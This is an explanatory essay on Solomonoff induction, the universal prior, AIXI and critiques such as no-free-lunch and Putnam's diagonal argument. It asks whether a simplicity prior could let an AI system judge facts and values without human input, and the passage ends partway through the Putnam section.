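# Whether a universal or simplicity prior could let an AI system evaluate the world without human input

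## What it means to evaluate the world, and what a prior is

In statistics and machine learning, a prior is the set of probabilities that a learner assigns to its hypotheses before it sees any data. A universal prior covers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and assigns more probability to those with shorter programs. Ray Solomonoff published the idea in 1964 as part of a general theory of prediction, now called Solomonoff induction. Supporters such as Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, suggest that it solves the problem of formalising the best possible learning from experience. Interest has recently revived, and Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, lists six papers from 2024 and 2025 that use the theory to help explain modern deep learning.

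If one prior suits every world, an AI system with that prior might not need human input to evaluate its surroundings. Whether that is plausible depends a good deal on what "evaluate" means and what counts as human input.

### Two senses of "evaluate"

Evaluating a situation can mean judging what is true or likely, or judging what is good. A system that forecasts floods from rainfall and river levels could predict the hour and height of every flood exactly without ranking a flooded valley as better or worse than a dry one. A town downstream that dreads the water and a farmer who looks forward to it because he relies on the silt can both use the same forecast.

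AI researchers usually write judgements of good and bad as numbers. An agent is a system that acts as well as predicts. At each step it receives a number called a reward, which its designers build it to maximise over time. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) splits every input to the agent into an ordinary observation and a reward, which in the simplest case is 1 for "good" and 0 for "bad". A utility function assigns each outcome, or each whole history, a number for how good it is. Hutter takes the sum of future rewards as the agent's utility, but a utility function can also score outcomes directly.

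A medical example from Rathmanner and Hutter shows how a decision depends on both probabilities and losses. After a test, the probability that a patient has cancer is 10%. Missing a real cancer has a loss of 1, treating or further testing a healthy patient has a loss of 0.01, and a correct decision has a loss of 0. (A table of losses is a utility function with the sign reversed.) Acting as though the patient has cancer then has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, while doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The doctor should therefore act, although the patient is probably healthy. If the treatment were dangerous, so that giving it needlessly had a loss of 0.2 instead of 0.01, the expected loss of acting would rise to 0.18 and the doctor should hold back. The decision changes even though the probability is still 10%, because it also depends on the losses, which cannot be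 read off the test result.

### Three kinds of human input

The phrase "without human input" is just as vague. People can contribute design choices, data or value judgements, and a system may lack one of these while depending heavily on the others.

Before the flood forecaster can learn anything, someone has to decide what it measures, how it encodes the readings, and which patterns it tries first. Sterkenburg calls it a basic lesson of machine learning that every learning algorithm has restrictive assumptions, known as inductive biases, which help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others.

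Human-made data are records of what people wrote, said or did. A language model learns mostly from text of this sort. River level readings are not human-made in this sense, because they depend on the river, even though people built the gauge.

Judgements of value specify which outcomes the system should prefer, whether through rewards, ratings or written instructions. Hutter writes that his agent learns from reward because humans will eventually be the environment it deals with, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong".

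A program that learns a board game purely by playing against itself uses no human data, but people still chose its learning method and set winning as its goal. The claim that a system uses no human data is therefore much weaker than the claim that it uses no human input.

### Hypotheses and Bayes' rule

A hypothesis here is anything that gives a probability to each possible series of observations. The hypothesis that a coin is fair gives heads a probability of 1/2 at every toss, whatever came before. The hypothesis that a deck of cards lies in a certain order gives one card a probability of 1 of coming next and every other card a probability of 0. Rathmanner and Hutter therefore use "hypothesis", "model" and "environment" for the same concept.

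The probability that a hypothesis gives to the data actually seen is its likelihood. Bayes' rule combines the likelihood with the prior:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

Here P(H) is the prior probability of hypothesis H, P(D | H) is the likelihood, or the probability of the data D if H is true, and P(H | D) is the posterior, or the probability of H given the data. The denominator P(D) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the hypotheses under consideration, which makes the posteriors sum to 1.

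Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, and it lands heads ten times in a row. The probability of this is 1/1,024 if the coin is fair and 1 if it is two-headed. A learner who initially thought the two equally likely should now put the odds at 1,024 to 1 in favor of the two-headed coin. A learner who initially thought that one coin in a hundred is two-headed should put them at 1,024 to 99, or a little over 10 to 1. Ten more heads would raise the second learner's odds to more than 10,000 to 1. Enough evidence can outweigh a prior, as long as the prior is not zero and the hypotheses give the evidence different probabilities.

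Competing hypotheses often agree on all the data observed so far. In the standard setting for Solomonoff induction, bits arrive one at a time and the learner gives a probability for the next one. Many other learning problems, such as sorting items into classes or fitting a curve, can be recast as predicting the next item in a sequence. Suppose the learner has seen 010101. The rule "repeat 01 forever" continues with 0, while "repeat 0101011 forever" and "print 01 three times, then print 1s" both continue with 1. All three rules give the six observed bits a likelihood of 1, so Bayes' rule leaves the ratios between their priors unchanged. The seventh bit will eliminate some of these rules, but the same problem then arises for the eighth, because any finite sequence can be reproduced both by rules that continue with 0 and by rules that continue with 1.

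A learner with no preference among sequences cannot learn to predict them. For example, a learner might give all 1,024 possible ten-bit sequences the same prior probability. Sixteen of these sequences begin with 010101, and of those, eight continue with 0 and eight with 1. After seeing 010101, the learner must therefore give the next bit even odds, and it must do the same after nine bits of perfect alternation.

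Everyday reasoning has the same gap, as Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate with a watch that shows one o'clock. The reading fits the hypothesis that it is one o'clock. It fits equally well if it is three and the watch is two hours slow, or if it is ten in the morning and a friend has put the watch forward three hours as a joke. The Greek philosopher Epicurus advised keeping every theory that is consistent with the observations, while Occam's razor favours the simplest. A simplicity prior partly follows both. It rules out no hypothesis but gives more weight to simpler ones, which requires a measure of simplicity.

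### Programs and Kolmogorov complexity

The usual measure of simplicity is length of description. *Algorithmic Complexity for Short Binary Strings Applied to Psychology* (2011) gives the example of a very long string of alternating zeros and ones, which the phrase "A million times 01" describes completely. English is a poor choice for this measure because its phrases are often vague and another language might have a shorter word for the same thing. Alan Turing's 1936 work made a precise alternative possible.

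A Turing machine is an abstract model of a computer. It has an endless tape, a head that reads one symbol at a time, and a fixed, finite table of rules that determines what the head writes, where it moves and when the machine halts. Computer scientists generally accept the Church–Turing thesis, which is that for any fixed procedure a person could follow, some Turing machine can carry it out.

Turing also showed that a single machine, called a universal Turing machine, can imitate all the others. Its input is a code for the machine to imitate, followed by the input that machine would have received. It then gives the same output as that machine would, which *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) writes as U(⟨T⟩ω) = T(ω), where U is the universal machine, ⟨T⟩ is the code for machine T, and ω is T's input. The tutorial *An Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction* gives an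 example with made-up bits. Suppose 1011000 is the code for a machine that squares numbers. Since 42 is 101010 in binary, the input 1011000101010 makes the universal machine square 42. To square 43, we keep the code and replace 101010 with 101011.

An input of this kind is a program, and it can also serve as the hypothesis that the data are what the program prints. A universal machine has a program for every computable pattern, so a list of all programs is a list of all computable hypotheses. The universal machine used to measure program length is called the reference machine, and choosing a different one gives different lengths.

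The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on the reference machine and then halts:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

*Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives examples of strings that can and cannot be compressed. The first n binary digits of π look patternless, but a fixed program can compute them from n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down. A string x of n coin tosses almost always needs about n bits, because no program is much shorter than "print x; halt". That program is slightly longer than x because it must mark where x ends. One simple method puts the length of x in front, which adds roughly 2 log₂ n + 1 bits, or about 21 bits for a string of 1,000. Fewer than one in a thousand strings can be shortened by more than ten bits, so a short program that fits a long run of data is rare.

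No program can compute K for every string. Grünwald and Vitányi prove this by contradiction. If such a program existed, another program could use it to search for the first number whose complexity is at least m, and print that number. The search program would consist of a fixed part plus the value of m, which takes at most about 2 log m bits. For large m that total is far below m, so the program would be a short description of a number whose shortest description is at least m bits long. A program can still find upper limits on K. For example, the size of a file compressed with gzip, plus the fixed length of the program that unpacks it, is an upper limit on K for the original file.

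### "Repeat 01" against a stored string

Suppose a learner has seen twenty bits, 01 repeated ten times, and considers three programs. The lengths below are assumed to keep the arithmetic easy. Each program gets a prior weight of 2^(−length), the chance that tosses of a fair coin would produce its bits in order, so every extra bit halves the weight.

| Program | Assumed length | Prior weight | Next bit |
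|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 for ever | 15 bits | 1 in 32,768 | 0 |
| Print 01 ten times, then 1s for ever | 22 bits | 1 in 4.2 million | 1 |
| Print a stored copy of the twenty bits, then 1s for ever | 30 bits | 1 in 1.07 billion | 1 |

All three programs reproduce the data, so each has a likelihood of 1 and the odds between them come entirely from the prior. The prior favors "repeat 01" over the stored copy by 2^15, or 32,768 to 1, but over the program that counts to ten by only 2^7, or 128 to 1. If these were the only candidates, the learner should assign a probability of about 99.2% to the next bit being 0, and nearly all of the remaining 0.8% would come from the counting program.

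More data lower the odds of the stored copy much faster than those of the counting program. After forty bits of alternation, a stored copy needs twenty more bits of program, and the odds against it grow to 2^35, about 34 billion to 1. The counting program only has to replace "ten" with "twenty", which adds almost nothing to its length. The rivals that remain plausible under a simplicity prior are therefore short rules with an exception built in, rather than long lists of raw data. If the twenty-first bit turns out to be 1, the probability of "repeat 01" drops to zero, and the counting program leads the stored copy by 256 to 1.

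To work as a prior over all programs, and not just three, the weights must sum to at most 1. The theory therefore requires that no valid program be the beginning of another, and Kraft's inequality then guarantees the bound. Solomonoff's full construction applies the same weighting to every program.

The result is a forecast of the next bit, based on program lengths that someone assumed and a machine that someone chose. It doesn't show whether a 0 would be better than a 1. Four views about how far such a method could go on its own recur in the literature. Hutter and other advocates hold that a universal prior is enough to learn any computable world from observation. Critics reply that every usable prior, including the universal one, contains assumptions. A third view accepts that the learner can predict but holds that judging outcomes requires values, which no predictive prior contains. A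 fourth holds that nobody needs to supply those values, because goals could come from learning itself or from reasoning about what is worth wanting.

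## The view that a universal prior is enough to learn any computable world

The most ambitious of the four views is that a learner needs to assume only that some program could generate what it observes. A universal prior would then lead it to accurate forecasts without being told whether the data were tides, share prices or speech. Leonid Levin made Solomonoff's mathematics rigorous, and Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg used it to develop an account of action and intelligence.

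The theorems came well after the idea. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, described four models of prediction, one of which set the prior probability of a sequence by the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine print it. He acknowledged in the abstract that the paper had few rigorous results. Sterkenburg credits Levin's work of 1970 and 1971 with the first precise framework. According to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Solomonoff first estimated the prediction error 14 years after the original paper.

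### The universal distribution

Suppose the world runs on an unknown program of at most *l* bits. Hutter's *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) begins by treating all 2^l strings of exactly *l* bits as equally likely programs. This includes shorter programs, because adding any bits after the end of a program doesn't change its output.

If *l* = 30, the 15-bit program "repeat 01" from the previous section can be followed by any of 2^15 = 32,768 endings, whereas a program that needs all 30 bits appears only once. Treating the 30-bit strings equally therefore gives the same odds as before. The share of strings that start with "repeat 01" is 2^15 / 2^30 = 2^(−15), and it is the same for any larger *l*, so the limit on program length can be dropped.

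Adding up the shares of all the programs that fit the data x gives the universal distribution:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), summed over the minimal programs p for which U(p) = x*

The notation x* means any output that begins with x. A program is minimal if it would no longer print x without its last bit. Including only minimal programs stops the sum from counting the same program again with every possible ending. M(x) is also the probability that the reference machine U's output will begin with x if its input is a series of fair coin tosses. The learner predicts that the next bit after x will be 0 with probability M(x0) / M(x).

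Supporters emphasize that this derivation starts from indifference. As the previous section showed, a learner that spreads its prior evenly over all ten-bit sequences can learn nothing. The argument from the "no free lunch" theorems that no learner can be universal relies on the same kind of even prior. Hutter replies that M spreads probability evenly over programs instead, and that running them on a universal machine produces a prior that favors patterns. Rathmanner and Hutter regard this as a fundamental justification for Occam's razor. However, the justification is relative to the machine, since a different U would turn the same coin tosses into different outputs.

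### Why the probabilities can sum to less than 1

Some programs print a few bits and then compute for ever without printing any more. Suppose that just three minimal programs print 01 first:

- a 3-bit program that prints 0 next
- a 5-bit program that prints 1 next
- a 4-bit program that prints nothing else.

Then M(01) = 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/16 = 7/32, while M(010) = 4/32 and M(011) = 1/32. The remaining 2/32 comes from the silent program. After 01, the learner assigns probability 4/7 to 0 and 1/7 to 1, which sum to 5/7.

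A function that can lose probability in this way is a semimeasure. (A probability measure is the special case in which none is lost.) No general procedure can identify all the silent programs and exclude them, because that would require solving Turing's halting problem. Levin instead included them by widening the class of hypotheses to every semimeasure that a program can approximate from below. Such a program prints estimates that rise towards the true value but don't indicate how close they are to it. A program can list all the members of this wider class, and a weighted mixture of them is also a member.

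Solomonoff also described a way to rescale the forecasts so that they sum to 1, which in the example would give 4/5 and 1/5. Others have left the sum below 1 and interpreted the shortfall as something like the probability that the universe ends. Sterkenburg finds that interpretation hard to reconcile with the theory's claim to generality, since the sequence itself could encode such an ending.

### A weighted mixture of hypotheses

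The universal distribution has a second form, closer to ordinary Bayesian statistics. Let μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on be the hypotheses, and let w(i) be the prior weight of μ_i. The mixture is

ξ(x) = Σ w(i) · μ_i(x), with w(i) = 2^(−K(μ_i))

where K(μ_i) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ_i. These hypotheses can involve chance, whereas each program in the sum for M prints one fixed output. Yet the two forms agree to within a constant factor.

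Random sources enter M as large families of programs that differ only in the random bits they consume. For a fair coin, the family can come from a program of *c* bits that copies the rest of its input to its output. To print a particular sequence x of *n* bits, this program needs x itself as the rest of the input, for a total length of *c* + *n*. It therefore contributes 2^(−c) × 2^(−n) to M(x), which amounts to a weight of 2^(−c) on the fair-coin hypothesis that every sequence of *n* bits has probability 2^(−n).

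### Dominance and the limit on extra loss

The main guarantee follows from one line of algebra. No term in the mixture is negative, so the whole sum is at least as large as any single term. M is itself a mixture of this kind for suitable weights, which gives the property called dominance:

M(x) ≥ w(i) · μ_i(x) for every hypothesis μ_i and every sequence x

In *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) explain the constant in terms of machines. If the code that makes U imitate another machine T is 10 bits long, then U gives each sequence at least 2^(−10), or 1/1,024, of the probability that T gives it.

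To turn dominance into a statement about forecasts, we need a way to score them. Log loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the bit that actually came. A forecast of 1 for the correct bit costs nothing, a forecast of 1/2 costs 1 bit, and a forecast of 1/4 costs 2 bits. The probabilities of successive bits multiply to give the probability of the whole sequence, so their log losses add up to −log M(x) for the universal forecaster and −log μ_i(x) for forecaster *i*. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides of the dominance inequality reverses it:

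−log M(x) ≤ −log μ_i(x) − log w(i)

The extra loss from using M instead of forecaster *i*, known as regret, is therefore at most −log w(i). If forecaster *i* has a prior weight of 1/1,024, the total regret never exceeds 10 bits, even after a billion forecasts. Sterkenburg, who doubts that the theory delivers a universal method, sets out the same proof and stresses that the limit holds on every sequence, with no assumption about where the data come from.

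For the sequence 010101…, we can compare M with the forecaster "repeat 01", which is always right and so has no loss. If that forecaster's program is 15 bits long, M's total loss is at most 15 bits. M loses at least 1 bit each time it gives the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less, so it can do this at most 15 times. This limit depends on the program's length, which in turn depends on the reference machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a sufficiently poor choice of reference machine can make the bounds arbitrarily large.

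### Solomonoff's error bound

Solomonoff's theorem is about how far the forecasts lie from the true probabilities. Let μ be the source that really generates the data, and average the regret of M over the sequences that μ produces. Dominance limits this average to about K(μ) bits, which is K(μ) × ln 2 in natural logarithms. The average regret splits into one term for each forecast, and each term is at least as large as the squared difference between the forecast and the true probabilities. The squared differences must then obey the same limit:

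Σ_t E[ Σ_a (M(a | x_<t) − μ(a | x_<t))² ] ≤ K(μ) · ln 2, plus a constant

The outer sum runs over all time steps and the inner sum over the possible next symbols *a*. The term x_<t is the data before step *t*, and E is the average over what μ might generate. If there are only two symbols and the forecasts sum to 1, the error on 0 equals the error on 1, so counting just one of them halves the upper limit to (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ).

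If the shortest program for the source has 100 bits, then, ignoring the constant, the squared errors on one symbol sum to at most 0.3466 × 100 = 34.66 over an unlimited future. A forecast that is off by 0.1, such as 60% instead of 70%, adds 0.01 to this sum. On average, therefore, at most 3,466 forecasts can be off by 0.1 or more. This is a poor guarantee for only 2,000 observations, but over a million forecasts it limits such errors to about one in 300. The limit would be ten times as high for a source ten times as complex.

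Good forecasts lead to good decisions too. Hutter considers a forecaster who must choose an action at each step and then suffers a loss between 0 and 1, according to any fixed table of losses. If L_μ is the total expected loss of someone who knows the true source, and L_M is the loss of someone who relies on the universal mixture, then

√L_M ≤ √L_μ + √(2 · K(μ) · ln 2)

For the 100-bit source the last term is about 11.8. When the informed decision-maker loses 10,000, the other loses at most about 12,500, or 25% more. When the informed decision-maker loses a million, the excess is at most 2.4%. The theorem holds for every table of losses within the range, including tables that rank the same outcomes in opposite orders, so somebody still has to supply the table.

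### Why supporters call the prior objective

A statistician usually picks a prior to suit the problem. Rathmanner and Hutter describe the universal prior as "completely objective", because it is meant to follow from principles that anyone could accept before seeing any data. Their case rests largely on the failures of the obvious alternative, treating all possibilities as equally likely.

Two people can each treat all possibilities as equally likely and still disagree enormously, because they count possibilities differently. For example, they might predict how many black balls will come up in 1,000 draws, with replacement, from an urn that contains black and white balls in an unknown ratio. One person treats every number of black draws, from 0 to 1,000, as equally likely, and so gives each number a probability of about 0.1%. The other treats every sequence of colours as equally likely. Since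 more sequences contain 500 black balls than any other number, the second person gives exactly 500 a probability of about 2.5%, and gives 1,000 a probability of roughly 1 in 10^301.

The universal prior is less sensitive to such changes of description. If a short program translates one way of describing the hypotheses into another, the complexity of each hypothesis changes by no more than about the translator's length. A 10-bit translator could change a hypothesis's prior probability by a factor of up to about 1,000, which a moderate amount of evidence would outweigh.

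An even spread also makes it impossible to confirm a general law. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace assumed that every success rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely, and derived the rule that after *n* successes in *n* trials, the probability of another success is (n + 1) / (n + 2). He believed that the sun had risen on each of the 1,826,213 days since the creation, and put the chance that it would not rise tomorrow at 1 in 1,826,215. Under the same assumption, the probability that it will rise on every one of the next 1,826,214 days is only 1/2, and the probability that it will always rise is zero, no matter how many sunrises people have seen. Under the universal prior, the hypothesis "always 1", where 1 stands for a sunrise, has a short program and so a positive weight, which each sunrise can raise towards 1.

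After *n* ones in a row, the main alternative to "always 1" is a program that prints *n* ones and then a 0, and this program has to specify *n*. M therefore gives a 0 as the next bit a probability of roughly 2^(−K(n)). Since 1,000,000 has a shorter description than 982,093, the learner assigns a higher probability to a 0 after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093. Hutter admits that this looks odd, but he points out that the error bound limits how frequent and how high such peaks can be, and that someone unsure of the exact count would average over them.

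Supporters also use the prior to assign probabilities to theories proposed after the evidence is known. Astronomers knew about the drift in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein's general relativity explained it, which raises the question of what prior a Bayesian should give such a theory. On Hutter's account, any theory H has a prior of 2^(−K(H)), no matter when someone thinks of it, because the full class of hypotheses always contained H. A theory that merely stores the unexplained observations has a low prior, like the stored copy in the previous section.

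Other priors can do better on particular sources, but only by a limited amount. If some rival prior w′ gives the true source μ a high probability, then w′ can serve as a code in which μ has a short description. It follows that, up to a constant,

K(μ) ≤ −log₂ w′(μ) + K(w′)

A rival computable by a 50-bit program can therefore improve on the universal prior's limit by at most about 50 bits. This is perhaps the strongest argument for the prior, because it concerns performance and does not depend on whether simplicity seems natural.

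It is less clear whether all this amounts to objectivity. Sunehag and Hutter derive Solomonoff induction from four demands on a learner: it should make predictions with programs, choose consistently between bets, start out indifferent between programs of the same length, and not change its mind about a prediction that the data have borne out. Their own example shows that the probabilities produced by the third demand depend on how the possibilities are encoded. A box contains an apple, an orange or a carrot. If the first bit of a code separates fruit from vegetables and the second separates apples from oranges, indifference gives the carrot a probability of 1/2. If each object has its own symbol, the carrot gets 1/3. Sunehag and Hutter narrow the choice by requiring the code to be the programs of a universal machine, but they take the machine as given.

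### What the guarantee assumes

Solomonoff's bound applies to sources that a program can compute, including random ones. Rathmanner and Hutter think this covers essentially any conceivable natural environment, because every physical system we know of follows precise rules. Even if they are wrong, dominance ensures that M does well wherever some computable forecaster does well, since M's loss can exceed the forecaster's by no more than a constant. For example, no program can compute a coin's bias if it is an incomputable number, but Laplace's rule is computable and estimates any bias from the observed frequencies, so M learns the bias too.

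The bound also limits the total error but not when the errors occur. A learner with little data has no assurance about its next forecast, and on sequences shorter than a typical program for translating between machines, the forecasts can be arbitrary. Hutter's remedy, which can help a great deal, is to put everything already known in front of the new data. Suppose a learner will see the same complicated picture over and over, and the shortest program for the picture has a million bits. The total bound allows up to about a million errors. After one viewing, though, the rest of the sequence has a very short description ("the same again"), and a refined bound, which measures complexity relative to the data so far, allows only a few more errors. In practice, the prior knowledge Hutter has in mind is the whole of science, which people gathered.

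Unlimited computation is the harder condition to relax. No program can calculate M exactly, so any real system would have to approximate it. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) studied how much of the guarantee still holds for an approximation. They considered a forecaster whose expected log loss, averaged over data from the universal mixture, is at most η bits above the minimum. Its extra squared error in a particular world μ can be as large as η × 2^K(μ), up to a constant factor. The extra error is only of order η when averaged over worlds according to the prior.

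Their proof builds a forecaster that fails only after a rare opening sequence. Suppose the mixture gives this sequence a probability of one in a billion. The forecaster copies the ideal one, except that after this opening it guesses 50–50 for the next million forecasts. Each guess adds at most 1 bit of loss, so the average loss under the mixture is at most a million divided by a billion, or 0.001 bits. But in a world that always begins with this opening and then follows a fixed pattern, the forecaster makes all million guesses. Each adds 1/2 to the squared error, for a total of 500,000.

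Li and Teng suggest this helps explain why language models can have strong average scores and still do badly in rare situations. The result only partly supports the view that a universal prior is enough. A nearly perfect approximation of the prior would work well in worlds that are typical under it, but might fail in a complex world that matters to us, and its average score would barely reflect that failure. Li and Teng see this as a reason to add training data for important but under-represented tasks, and someone has to decide which tasks those are.

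### From prediction to action: AIXI

An agent's actions, unlike a forecaster's predictions, affect what it observes next. Hutter's agent AIXI deals with this by treating each hypothesis as an environment, a program that takes in the agent's actions and returns percepts. Each percept consists of an observation o_t and a reward r_t.

In words, AIXI considers every policy, meaning every rule for choosing the next action from the history so far. It works out how much reward each policy would collect in each computable environment, weights the environments by simplicity, and follows the policy with the highest weighted total. Written with the discounted rewards that Sunehag and Hutter use as their example, the choice is

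π* = argmax_π Σ_i 2^(−K(ν_i)) · E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | π, ν_i ]

Here π is a policy, ν_i is an environment, and "argmax" selects the policy that makes the sum largest. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The universal prior gives each environment an initial weight of 2^(−K(ν_i)), and as percepts arrive, Bayes' rule removes or downgrades the environments that fit them badly. The rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are separate from the prior and reach the agent as part of its input.

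An example shows how the two work together. An agent has ten turns at a machine with two levers, and for simplicity later rewards count as much as earlier ones. In environment A, with weight 1/4, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives nothing. In environment B, with weight 1/16, the left lever gives nothing and the right lever gives a reward of 3.

| Policy | Reward in A | Reward in B | Weighted total |
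|---|---|---|---|
| Always pull left | 10 | 0 | 2.50 |
| Always pull right | 0 | 30 | 1.88 |
| Pull left, then switch if it pays nothing | 10 | 27 | 4.19 |
| Pull right, then switch if it pays nothing | 9 | 30 | 4.13 |

The best policy starts with the left lever and switches if it gives no reward. The agent experiments without being told to, because the first pull reveals which environment it is in, and that information is worth more than the turn it might waste. If the right lever's reward in environment B is 5 instead of 3, starting with the left lever and switching scores 5.31, while starting with the right and switching scores 5.38, so the agent should start with the right. As in the medical example, changing the rewards changes the decision even though the probabilities stay the same.

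AIXI's guarantee is weaker than the one for forecasting. A forecaster sees the next bit whatever it predicted, but an agent that never pulls a lever never learns what reward it gives. A later section describes priors under which AIXI behaves badly for this reason. By construction, AIXI has the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Legg and Hutter turned this average into a measure of intelligence, the Legg–Hutter score, on which AIXI is the best possible agent. AIXI ranks first by definition because the score and the agent use the same weights, so its rank is not separate evidence that the weights are right.

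### Universal AI as the end of the scale

The idea is still current at Google DeepMind. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a company report whose authors include Hutter and Legg, places AI systems on a continuum. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly matches a median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all of them. Universal AI, which the report defines as AIXI, is at the far end of the continuum. Real systems could approach it but never reach it.

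Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI is a method of learning, so it should be compared with the design and training procedure of a language model. A fair test against a finished model would first give AIXI the same training data. A specialised system might still beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, because AIXI's advantage is only certain to appear as the range of tasks grows towards all computable ones.

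They also address where the agent's goals come from. In their account, the agent does not know the true reward function, the rule that assigns rewards to what happens. It starts with every computable reward function as a hypothesis, gives simpler ones more prior probability, and updates these probabilities as rewards come in. The agent thus learns which rule generates its reward signal, rather than working out what is good from simplicity alone. It learns this from the signal itself, which Genewein and colleagues describe as giving "partial information about the task". Without the signal, it could not check its guesses about reward. The third view concerns where that signal comes from. The designers must also choose how to weigh early rewards against late ones, because, according to the report, no single answer is optimal for tasks without a fixed end.

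It is uncertain how much this theory explains about present systems. Training a large model to predict text by minimising log loss can be seen as a limited approximation of the universal mixture, and adding search and planning would then follow AIXI's design. Genewein and colleagues think this somewhat supports the idea that current methods could lead to superintelligence, but they call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive. They also accept that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, and compare it to thermodynamics, which is not enough on its own to design an engine.

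Another weakness they list is that AIXI is not computable, so it lies outside its own class of hypotheses and cannot represent itself, or another agent like it, as part of the world. A 2025 extension of the theory addresses this with a class of environments that can contain other universal agents. The report also includes the objection that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong standard for a system that has to be useful in ours. One response would be to consider fewer worlds, though by the report's own account this would require strong additional assumptions. A milder response would be to choose a reference machine on which the worlds we care about have shorter programs.

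## The view that every usable prior carries assumptions of its own

The guarantees in the previous section hold for a prior that no program can compute. Critics think a prior that a machine could use cannot have the same guarantees, because it must suit some worlds better than others. They also think its designers cannot determine from mathematics alone which worlds to favor.

### Priors as premises

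Most philosophers who rely on Bayes' rule do not expect it to provide a prior. The subjective Bayesian view, which goes back to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, holds that rationality requires a person's probabilities to be consistent with one another and to respond properly to evidence, but leaves the prior open. The philosopher Colin Howson defended this position in *Hume's Problem* (2000) and treated Bayesian reasoning as a kind of logic. A Bayesian calculation can be correct without showing that its prior is right, just as a deduction can be valid without showing that its premises are true.

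The two learners in the earlier coin example saw the same ten heads but arrived at very different odds. Howson would say neither made a mistake, because each reasoned correctly from different assumptions.

Howson argues that the universal prior also carries an assumption about the world, because it is restricted to computable sources. Supporters reply that nature is computable, which Sterkenburg considers hard to evaluate. Much of the argument below concerns their safer reply, that the universal forecaster does well wherever any computable forecaster does.

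More data often reduces disagreement between priors, but some disagreements remain no matter how much data is collected. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, give the example of the Current Population Survey in the United States, where more than 40% of income reports are missing. Suppose that exactly 40% of people don't answer, and that half of those who do earn less than $50,000. The share of the population earning less than $50,000 could then be anything from 30% to 70%. Surveying ten times as many people at the same response rate would not narrow this range. To get a single figure, an analyst has to add an assumption, such as that the people who didn't answer have similar incomes to those who did, which gives 50%. Solomonoff's error bound doesn't help with the missing incomes, because it covers only forecasts of data that are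 eventually observed.

### No free lunch

In the 1990s, the computer scientists David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the no-free-lunch theorems. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. A learner has tried six kinds and found none tasty. The last two kinds, A and B, may each be tasty or not, and the table counts the mistakes that three guesses would make in each of the four cases.

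| Truth about A and B | Guess: neither is tasty | Guess: both are tasty | Guess: only B is tasty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is tasty | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Only B is tasty | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only A is tasty | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both are tasty | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When every possible labeling gets the same weight, any way of guessing is wrong half the time on average, no better than a coin toss. A learner that expects more of the same does no better than one that expects the opposite, however many features or bowls there are. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. For example, cross-validation, which tests candidate rules on data held back from training and keeps the best one, would have no more formal justification than keeping the worst.

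The conclusion depends entirely on the equal weights. R. Bharat Rao and colleagues pointed out in 1995 that these weights describe a random universe in which nobody can learn anything, much like the even prior over ten-bit sequences in the first section. Wolpert answered that anyone who prefers different weights has to justify them, since for every weighting that favors one algorithm, another favors its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert has to justify his own weights too, and that he gives no good reason to think possible worlds have objective probabilities. These critics therefore agree with Hutter about the equal weights.

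They keep a weaker claim that needs no averaging. For any fixed rule that leads from data to conclusions, there is some situation in which it does badly and another rule does well. The philosopher Gordon Belot has proved versions of this for computable learners that predict endless sequences of bits. Every such learner has an "evil twin" that succeeds only where the learner fails. Every learner also has a rival that succeeds wherever the learner does and in other cases too, so no learner is best, though some are better than others, contrary to Wolpert's slogan.

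Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard algorithms were never meant to work from data alone. Such an algorithm takes both data and a set of hypotheses that the user considers reasonable, and it is guaranteed to do well relative to that set. People therefore make the assumptions explicitly, as one of their design choices.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

No computable method can match the universal forecaster, which looks like an exception because its regret against every computable forecaster has a fixed limit. Hilary Putnam showed this limitation of computable methods in 1963, in a critique of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction. He proved that no method can both eventually detect every computable pattern and be carried out by a program.

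To see why, take any computable forecaster and build a sequence against it, one bit at a time:

1. Run the forecaster on the bits so far to get its probabilities for 0 and for 1.
2. Write down a bit to which it gives a probability of 1/2 or less. There is always at least one, because the two probabilities sum to at most 1. If both qualify, write 0.
3. Repeat with the longer sequence.

These steps are themselves a program, so the sequence is computable. Yet the forecaster never gives the bit that actually comes more than an even chance, however long it watches. It loses at least 1 bit at every step, while a forecaster that simply follows the recipe loses nothing, so its regret grows without limit. (If a program can only approximate the forecaster's probabilities, it can choose a bit whose probability is certainly below 0.6, and the forecaster still never learns.)

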